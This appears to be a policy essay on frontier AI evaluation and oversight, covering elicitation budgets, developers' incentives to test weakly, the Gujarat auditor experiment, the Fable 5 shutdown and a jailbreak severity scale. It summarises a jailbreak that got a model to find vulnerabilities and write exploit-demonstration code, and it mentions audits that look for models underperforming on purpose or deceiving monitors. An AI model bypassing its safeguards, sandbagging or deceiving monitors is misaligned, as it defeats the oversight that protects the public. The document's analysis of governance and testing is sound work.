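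Stronger elicitation can change a score a great deal. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by UK AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far more computing than testers usually allow. They allowed five million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 64,000 in a typical published test. They raised the budget for FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, from about one million tokens to ten million, and let the models submit up to 999 answers to each task. Performance in cyberattack, mathematics and several other fields kept improving well past the usual budgets.

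The shortfall may also grow as models improve. Newer models made better use of the large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably, so tests with a fixed budget can miss more of a new model's ability than of an old one's. A developer that repeats last year's tests exactly may be testing more weakly without realizing it. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their techniques simple and treat their results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve.

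Their hacking tests gave the model feedback on whether each attempt had worked. That is fairly realistic, because an attacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has succeeded. Someone designing a pathogen doesn't get feedback that quickly, so the gains from repeated attempts may not carry over to biology.

The evidence on harnesses is more mixed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites an earlier result for Claude Sonnet 3.5, now an old model, which solved 33% of a set of programming tasks with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), capable models built harnesses for weaker ones. The gains were large across 72 runs but smaller for stronger tested models, because they made fewer errors for the harness to correct. The tasks tested reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions, so they are only loosely relevant to weapons or hacking. Strong models can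 still gain a lot from a harness, as Astra did when it improved by 37 points on ARC-AGI-3.

### What the developer saves

Suppose a developer has run its usual tests, found nothing alarming, and must decide whether to test more thoroughly. Let $p$ be the chance that the model is over the threshold, and $d$ the added chance that better tests would reveal this if it is true. The better tests cost $c$, and withholding the model would cost the developer $L$. If the developer releases a model that is over the threshold, outsiders later expose this with probability $q$, and the developer then pays a penalty $F$.

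If the better tests reveal a crossing, the developer loses $L$ but escapes an expected penalty of $qF$. Better testing therefore pays only if

$$p \times d \times (qF - L) > c.$$

As an illustration, suppose withholding the model would cost the developer $500 million and weak testing carries a 20% chance of exposure. The penalty must then exceed $2.5 billion before the developer gains from better testing, even if the testing is free.

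Cheaper tests would do little to change a developer's mind, because the cost of testing is small by comparison. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an outside audit lasting several months would cost $1 million or more. If $p$ is 0.2, $d$ is 0.5 and the tests cost $1 million, the required penalty rises only from $2.5 billion to $2.55 billion. The fines in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex could have run to millions of dollars, a small fraction of that penalty, so nearly all of $F$ would have to come from lawsuits, lost customers or sanctions under the agreement itself.

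By this formula, when $qF$ is smaller than $L$, better testing becomes less profitable as $p$ rises. A developer that suspects its model is over the threshold therefore has the strongest financial reason to avoid better testing.

In this model, a developer cares only about money and obeys the agreement once it knows whether its AI system crosses the threshold. Real developers also care about the people their systems might harm, some of them a good deal, so a smaller penalty would deter them from testing weakly. The loss from withholding a system, $L$, also varies. If the developer could release the system after a short delay, or with stronger safeguards, $L$ might fall to $50 million and the required penalty to $250 million. An agreement with severe consequences for crossing a threshold gives its signatories more reason to avoid finding out that they have crossed it.

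Developers also have to build tests long before they know which model will need them. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled this problem formally. They place danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and give the tests a sensitivity $r(y)$ at each level $y$. The tester's estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test detects, which makes it a lower bound. If the model's true level is $y_t$ and the threshold is $y^*$, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

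$$\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

Suppose the threshold is at danger level 5 and models have reached level 10. If the tests have a modest sensitivity of about 0.5 at every level, the chance of missing the crossing is just under 10%. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built the harder tests, that chance rises to about 40%. If the threshold itself lies well inside the poorly tested range, the chance of a miss exceeds 80%. Even when tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 throughout detect the crossing, danger has by then risen another 1.5 levels on average, compared with 0.5 levels when the tests are four times as sensitive.

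The problem is worse because nobody knows how quickly danger rises with general ability. A developer that extrapolates from past estimates that were too low will build its next tests for the wrong levels. Bova and colleagues then add competition by assuming that investment in new tests falls as commercial rewards grow. In that case, the early tests work for a while and the estimates even improve, but the models eventually become too capable for the tests, and the estimates fall far below the real danger. They also describe motivated reasoning under a deadline, in which a team dismisses a warning as a false positive and then designs new tests to justify the dismissal.

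Bova and colleagues took the assumption that investment falls from earlier models of technology races, so their simulation shows what would follow from such a fall but is not evidence that developers behave this way. They also left out false alarms and did not fit the simulation to any real set of tests. Its most useful lesson is that a run of low scores can mean either that AI models are safe or that testing has stopped keeping up with them.

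### Why outsiders can't simply assume the worst

The economic argument known as unravelling implies that weak testing should be self-defeating. Sellers of excellent products have good reason to prove their quality. Once they do, buyers think less of sellers who stay silent, so those with the next best products prove their quality too. This continues until only sellers of the worst products stay silent. By the same reasoning, a developer with a safe model would publish the tests that show it is safe, and everyone should treat silence as a bad sign.

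The argument works only if everyone knows that the developer has tested its model. Suppose 20% of models are over the threshold, and developers publish when they test a model and find it safe but otherwise say nothing. If every developer tests, every silent developer has a model over the threshold. If nine in ten test, a silent developer's model is over the threshold 71% of the time. If only three in ten test, the figure is 26%, not far above the 20% for all models. Outsiders then can't distinguish a developer that avoids testing on purpose from one that hasn't got round to it.

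Frontier developers usually publish system cards with reassuring scores, which create much the same problem as silence. If the probability that a model is dangerous starts at the same 20%, a clean result lowers it to about 2% when the test would catch nine in ten dangerous models, but only to about 15% when the test would catch three in ten. Without information in the system card about how hard the testers tried, readers can't tell which kind of test the developer ran.

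Outsiders can draw firmer conclusions when a company refuses them access than when it tests its own model weakly. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditing standards provide, and that there be a fair way to arbitrate disagreements. But a developer that never ran the harder test has no results to refuse, so auditors would see no refusal to count against it.

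### Who paid the auditors in Gujarat

Pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence of how much this kind of incentive matters. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

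Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. At the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

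Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new arrangement cut these false reports by 80%. The plants responded by reducing their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the reductions concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where someone else chose and paid them than at the plants that hired them. This is perhaps the most informative result for AI, because it makes it unlikely that the experiment just attracted more honest or more skilful auditors.

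The experiment can't show how much each part of the package contributed, although Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay itself helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Repeat readings do little if auditors still expect plants to hire them for being lenient, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work.

The effect may be weaker in AI. Two technicians who measure the same chimney with the same equipment can expect similar results, but two evaluators of a language model often can't. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while AI has only a handful of specialised evaluators. Finally, Gujarat's regulator wanted the reform. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief on the study's influence on policy, emphasises that the regulator took part from the start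 and approved the changes under study. Developers drafting a release agreement would have to impose such a system on themselves.

### Reasons to test hard anyway

Developers sometimes decide against their own apparent interest. OpenAI, for example, treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability as a precaution. Such cases are some evidence that the incentive to test weakly is not overwhelming.

Part of the explanation may be commercial. A developer that calls its model too dangerous for general release is also telling customers and investors how powerful it is. The appeal to customers depends on the danger. Many organisations, such as companies that defend networks, would pay for a model that can find unknown flaws in hardened software, but very few legitimate customers want help with a pathogen.

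A developer also loses little by calling a model dangerous if it can still sell the model. OpenAI began rolling out Astra two days after declaring it Critical, so $L$ in the formula was small. The same company might test less eagerly under an agreement that barred sales for months after a Critical determination. Its openness about Astra is good evidence of how developers behave under their own policies, but weak evidence of how they would behave under a binding withholding rule.

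Reputation gives a developer a more lasting reason to be careful. The developer will face the same governments, customers and evaluators when it releases its next model, and a disaster traced to a model it had barely tested could be ruinous. But rivals would share the damage. Brundage and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as an example of one company's failure setting back a whole industry, including its safer members. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore test less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

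Lawsuits could in principle supply the missing billions, since a serious attack on infrastructure might cause more than $2.5 billion in damage. However, victims would have to trace the attack to a particular model, and no court can collect more than a company has. Liability can also discourage testing if courts punish a developer more severely for what it knew than for what it failed to find out. A company that tested thoroughly, found the danger and released the model anyway would have created written evidence against itself. Courts can reduce this problem by judging a developer by what a careful one would have discovered.

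Insurers might then reward good testing with lower premiums, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They acknowledge that insuring AI is harder than insuring cars, because a single AI failure could cause losses across the world at once.

### What would change the calculation

A release agreement could take some of the choice away from developers by setting a minimum standard of elicitation, which might specify the number of attempts, the token budget, the quality of the harness and a model version without refusals. A fixed budget would soon be too small, given what McFadyen and colleagues found about newer models. They recommend reporting performance as a function of the computing used. Signatories could build on this by agreeing that a developer may not declare a model below the threshold while its performance is still climbing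 steeply with the budget. The rule would also have to cover time limits and caps on the number of steps, because these can make performance level off before the model reaches its limit.

A standard can specify the amount of testing more easily than the skill behind it. A developer could satisfy the rule by spending 50 million tokens on a clumsy harness. Brundage and colleagues have a similar concern. They want auditors to be free to choose their own metrics and elicitation methods because a standard process could lock in immature ones.

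Disclosing effort is easier and would make unravelling more likely to work. If each system card gave the attempts, tokens, tools, further training and exact model version behind every important score, a developer that had tested thoroughly would want readers to know, and a vague card would start to look suspicious. Readers still couldn't tell whether a team had stopped testing as soon as it liked the answer. To show that it hadn't, the team has to write down its questions, metrics and criteria for success before it sees any results. Scientists call this pre-registration, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for audits.

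Random repeat tests would bring in the check that Gujarat used, and they work best before release. Let $r$ be the chance that a repeat test catches a crossing the developer missed through weak testing, and $P$ the penalty for that failure. A developer that tests weakly then has a chance $r$ of losing the release anyway and paying $P$ as well. Leaving aside the cost of testing, thorough work pays if

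$$rP + (1-r)(qF-L) > 0.$$

If nobody would expose the model after release, $q$ is zero. With $L$ still at $500 million, $P$ must exceed $2 billion when $r$ is 0.2, but only $125 million when $r$ is 0.8. There are far fewer frontier models than factories, so signatories could repeat the important tests on most models near a threshold instead of a random fifth.

However, the repeat test has to be better than the original, or it will miss the same things and $r$ will stay close to zero. The penalty should also depend on whether the developer met the agreed standard of effort. A developer that tested properly but got the wrong answer has met its obligations, and punishing it would discourage others from admitting mistakes.

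The remedy closest to the Gujarat experiment is to change who pays the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would select and pay them, so that no company could hire its own. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period.

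Gujarat already had compulsory rotation when 29% of its audits falsely reported compliance, so rotation alone deserves little weight. The common fund is more promising, but the published plan includes neither random assignment nor repeat tests, and Duflo and colleagues would expect it to be weaker without them. Evaluators also need developers to give them access to the next model, and Brundage and colleagues note that this need may put pressure on them to soften their findings. A fund could remove the pressure from fees without solving the access problem, unless the signatories also gave up the right to choose which evaluators get access.

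Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | Rough cost | What the auditors can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with access to several versions of one system through the developer's interface | $300,000–600,000 | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and deliberate concealment |
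| AAL-2 | Months at least, with internal documents, staff interviews and partial access to the model's workings | $1 million or more | Problems in systems they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models and records | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with inspections of hardware and sites | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

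They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-1 isn't enough to settle a disputed threshold determination, because it can miss the same capabilities that a weak internal test would miss. At AAL-2, auditors reproduce a sample of the developer's own evaluations, probe the model more aggressively and look for signs that it underperforms on purpose. They should be able to detect whether the developer has picked its most favourable results. The extra few hundred thousand dollars is small compared with a $500 million release, but finding enough qualified people may be harder than finding the money.

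The proposal is more cautious about payment, requiring the money to come from someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues in January 2026 considered very difficult to achieve. At the lower levels they rely on disclosure, limits on how much revenue an auditor gets from one client, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. They also called for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. Signatories needn't wait for AAL-3 to introduce independent payment, since the obstacles to AAL-3 mostly concern access and monitoring, and paying an AAL-2 auditor from a common fund requires no new technology.

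## Can a government or an outside evaluator overrule the developer?

A government can sometimes overrule the developer. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to take two models offline three days after releasing them. No outside evaluator is known to have comparable authority over a frontier developer.

A government or an outside evaluator might use any of four powers to overrule a developer. The power to test a model requires access, which only the developer can grant before release unless a law compels it. The power to publish means being free to tell others what the tests found. The power to delay a release can come from a law or from a request that the developer would rather not refuse. The power to forbid means being able to keep a model off the market, or remove it, against the developer's wishes.

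Outside evaluators test unreleased models by invitation and publish what their contracts allow. The US government also tests models by agreement, but one release was delayed at its request, and it has ordered access to two models cut off. In the European Union, the European Commission has the legal power to test models and forbid them. The powers of American states are mostly limited to demanding information and fining companies that break their own published promises.

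### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, received the less protected Mythos 5. A day later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered a new essay by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. He wanted frontier models to be rigorously tested and unsafe releases to be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". In the essay, he proposed the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, as a model for the regulator.

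The government blocked his company's release two days later, though by a very different process. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive on 12 June that suspended foreign nationals' access to both models. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as customers abroad. It did not cover American citizens, but it took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

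Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the administration said it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Bove also cited a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If those requests came before the directive, it was the government's second attempt to get the model withdrawn.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's concern to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

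Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow. It argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. When it later tested this claim, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in these results, but the government could have repeated the comparison fairly easily, because it had the Amazon report and access to the same public models.

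More broadly, the company objected to the standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks. It doubted that any developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It saw the danger in universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour at once, and nobody had found one for Fable 5.

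The government has a reasonable defense. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, a newsletter from a research non-profit, pointed out that Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5 too great a cyber risk for public release. Only Fable 5's safeguards separated the public from that model, so if people could easily get past them, Fable 5 would carry much of the same risk.

The dispute was therefore almost entirely about the safeguards, not the underlying model's capabilities. Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The two sides disagreed about how much one narrow bypass, found within days of release, revealed about the chance of a worse one.

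Anthropic's evidence on that point was substantial but limited. Before launch, its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Suppose they spent 3,000 hours, and that universal jailbreaks turn up at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour of skilled work. The chance of finding none is

$$e^{-3000\lambda},$$

which falls below 5% once $\lambda$ exceeds about one per 1,000 hours. The testing would thus be good evidence against a jailbreak that takes 500 hours to find, but weak evidence against one that takes 2,000. Attackers could put that much work into a public model within days. Most would be less skilled than the testers, and Anthropic also monitors use so that it can shut down attacks that get through, but the calculation doesn't make the government's worry look silly.

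The process is harder to defend. The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. By the evening of 12 June, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and the company had to infer which report had prompted the order. Neither of Anthropic's accounts mentions a hearing before the order took effect or a formal appeal afterwards. Anthropic complied with the order, but it disagreed publicly and negotiated.

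Anthropic's options in court were probably narrow too. The directive seems likely to have rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said that the process used here did not meet that standard.

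The directive's scope was also unclear to customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses with international staff to prepare to block or reroute access to the models until the scope became clearer.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the report. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That finding favors Anthropic, but it also implies that the old safeguards had not been enough to keep the model on the market, even though CAISI rated them highly.

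On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5, the less protected model, came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. In a letter, he reportedly said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised designated government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards.

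Anthropic compromised by blocking behaviour it regarded as routine defensive work, and the government compromised by accepting a model that someone will probably jailbreak again. Neither published a threshold that Fable 5 exceeded on 12 June but not on 30 June, so other developers can't learn from the case what would get their own models recalled.

### A scale for the next jailbreak

Anthropic responded to this gap by drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

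An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and breadth is how many tasks or targets it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

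Assessors may raise the provisional level, for example if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others, but they may not lower it. This is a sensible protection against a developer that wants to argue for lowering an awkward score. It helps less if the developer controls the original scoring, because a low score on capability gain can settle the outcome before this rule matters.

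The choice of baseline matters even more. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would score CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. That seems right for a flaw that defenders know about. But the baseline also includes other AI models, so a developer that releases a capable model with weak safeguards can lower the severity score of jailbreaks in other developers' models.

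If Anthropic's comparison tests were right, the Amazon technique would probably have scored CJS-0. To contest that score, the government would have had to show that the technique gave attackers something new. That would at least have been a clearer argument than the one the two sides had in June. The draft has no procedure for settling disagreements over scores, and no rule on the level at which a government should restrict a model. Anthropic calls it an early draft and has asked for criticism.

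### Early access and the delay of GPT-5.6

On 2 June, ten days before the Fable directive, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026) reports that the order directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The Center for AI Safety instead describes the period as 30 days before general release. The difference matters to a developer that wants to release a model quickly, because on MeriTalk's account 30 days is a maximum and public release may still be some time away when the period ends.

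The framework does not bind developers. The order expressly rules out using it as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer may decline to hand over its model, or may hand it over and then release it even if the government dislikes the results. In early August the government introduced a voluntary pre-release security review for advanced models, but its parameters were still unclear in mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

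The order also divided testing among several security bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), instead of giving CAISI the central role. Within days, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, which would leave it able to test models but not to make the results public. The public learned of CAISI's favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic, which had an interest in sharing it, and might not have learned of an unfavourable one.

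The government got OpenAI to limit its next release without ordering it to. On 26 June, the company previewed its GPT-5.6 models with a "small group of trusted partners" and delayed a wider release at the government's request. The government's reported concern was cybersecurity, as with Fable 5. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and objected to "this kind of government access process" becoming the long-term default.

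At the time, Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI could see what had happened to a rival that reportedly refused to withdraw a model voluntarily, so its consent to the government's request is poor evidence that it agreed about the risk. The request was not legally binding, yet it delayed the release. A release agreement that relied on such requests would work only while the government was willing to use stronger measures, and OpenAI would have no more right to an explanation than Anthropic had.

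### What European and state law allow

The European Union has the clearest written powers. Its AI Act makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require the developer to provide access to the model through the developer's interface or to the source code. It can do this when the developer's documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or to investigate systemic risk, which broadly means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

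Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that the developer restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of $50 billion, the fine could be up to $1.5 billion, three times the $500 million that withholding a model cost in the earlier illustration of weak testing.

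These powers let the Commission overrule a developer on the test results and the release, although a developer can contest the classification that brings its model under the strictest rules. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so the Commission will often be acting on one that people already use. Its authority also covers only the European market, so a company could withdraw a model there and continue to sell it elsewhere.

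California decides much less. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework for up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims.

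Under SB 53, a California court could therefore decide whether OpenAI had kept its promise about misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, but not whether OpenAI's threshold was too high or the model was too dangerous to sell. The law also gives companies some reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. In June, Amodei described all three states' laws as transparency legislation, which Anthropic had supported, and argued that it was time for binding rules. The three laws give the public and regulators more evidence about a model and make it riskier for a company to misdescribe its own tests. None of them requires a state body to approve a model before release.

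### The halting power proposed to Congress

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to improve AI, and a pace of development tied to progress on safety. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that the government would get the authority to halt development of a model that became too powerful to contain easily.

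Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek account of the plan. The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety and security. Someone would therefore have to determine both how capable the model is and whether its safeguards have kept up. The Fable 5 dispute suggests that the second question will be more contentious.

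Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, and has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is a real sacrifice for the company, but the 14-day trial suggests that a developer will do much less alone than it asks the law to require of everyone.

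The plan faces opposition from both critics and supporters of strict AI rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that President Trump has rejected calls for guardrails and warned that strict rules would slow the United States down, and that Representative Greg Casar responded to the plan by demanding a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

Congress already had several bills that would create some power to stop a model. None had become law by the start of December.

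| Bill | Who could act | When | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Before release | Review a model for 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and make recommendations that the developer would generally have to carry out |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | When a company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Suspend or restrict its AI development |
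| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | After a reportable incident | Order a slowdown or shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | From the start, until it is fully staffed and has set safety rules | Oversee a pause on training large models and releasing new ones |

The American AI Security Act comes closest to providing for a government decision on a single disputed release. Developers would have to give the NSA the model and information about its training, tests and deployment plans, and the NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. That rule would protect companies from indefinite delay, but it would also let models through by default if the agency had too few staff to finish its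 reviews on time.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill under which licensed independent organisations would assess companies' practices and suspension would be reserved for imminent catastrophe. A power like this would suit an emergency better than a borderline model. A model slightly above a threshold for hacking would probably not qualify for suspension, since the danger would depend on who used it and how.

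The AI Kill Switch Act has a larger gap. It applies to systems that companies offer to third parties and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Homeland Security could not use it to stop the release of a model that had misbehaved only in tests. Once a covered model was in use, though, a developer that ignored an emergency order would owe $20 million a day, or $500 million after 25 days.

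The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). This threshold avoids disputes over test results, but it would cover harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

Unpassed bills expire when a new Congress convenes in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judged in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters seemed to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI, but that the shape of any legislation was still unclear.

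### Outside evaluators can advise

Developers generally describe outside testing as support for their own decisions. In a technical report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) explains that internal teams typically assess a model's capabilities and safeguards, while outsiders can complement that work and confirm its conclusions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats outside evaluations as "additional evidence for claims". An evaluator in this role can tell a developer that it is wrong, but the developer decides how to respond.

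The best evidence on how developers respond comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper by Casper, Singh and two colleagues, published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. Many did not call for a response, but the researchers classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks.

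Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk, and 154 of them (86%) received no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. The researchers found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

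A company that gave no public response didn't necessarily ignore the finding. It may have fixed the problem without announcing it, perhaps to avoid alerting attackers to a weakness. It may also have announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, or examined the finding and concluded that it was wrong. The 25 findings with a qualifying response are therefore a minimum. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the other 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Even when a company did respond publicly, its fix may not have worked.

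A silent fix has limited value for a release agreement, however, because neither a rival asked to withhold its own model nor the evaluator who found the problem can verify a repair that the developer hasn't disclosed. Casper and colleagues recommend formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up, like those in food, drugs and transport.

Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 is the kind of response the study was looking for, since the company publicly credited it to Amazon's report. But Anthropic made the change after the government had forced the model offline, so it was responding to government pressure as well as to the Amazon researchers' finding.

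Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could strengthen the outsiders' position. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September, and by November Anthropic had begun working with some and OpenAI with its four assessors. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported that Representative Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, welcomed Anthropic's pledge but thought it would have limited effect if the company could not control its models.

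More than 100 researchers and practitioners set out what they thought such pledges should include in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They listed five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent of the company, with full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree, with each other or with the company's staff.
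- Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their findings, with only time-limited redactions to protect interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate, in court or by cutting off funding, when findings are unflattering.
- Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

These conditions would greatly improve the powers to test and to publish. An evaluator with full access would be unlikely to miss a capability because it had the wrong version of the model or only four days to work, and one that could contact the board directly could challenge management before a release. The second condition is especially useful for disputed determinations, because it would reveal disagreements that a single agreed summary tends to hide.

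None of the five conditions includes a power to delay or forbid a release. An embedded evaluator who found that a model was over the threshold could tell the board and then, after any redactions, the public. If redaction wasn't finished before launch, the public would learn of the finding only after the model was available. Signatories could fix this fairly easily by agreeing that a developer won't release a model while an evaluator's adverse finding is awaiting redaction. This would let evaluators delay a release briefly without deciding whether it goes ahead.

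### Models that anyone can test

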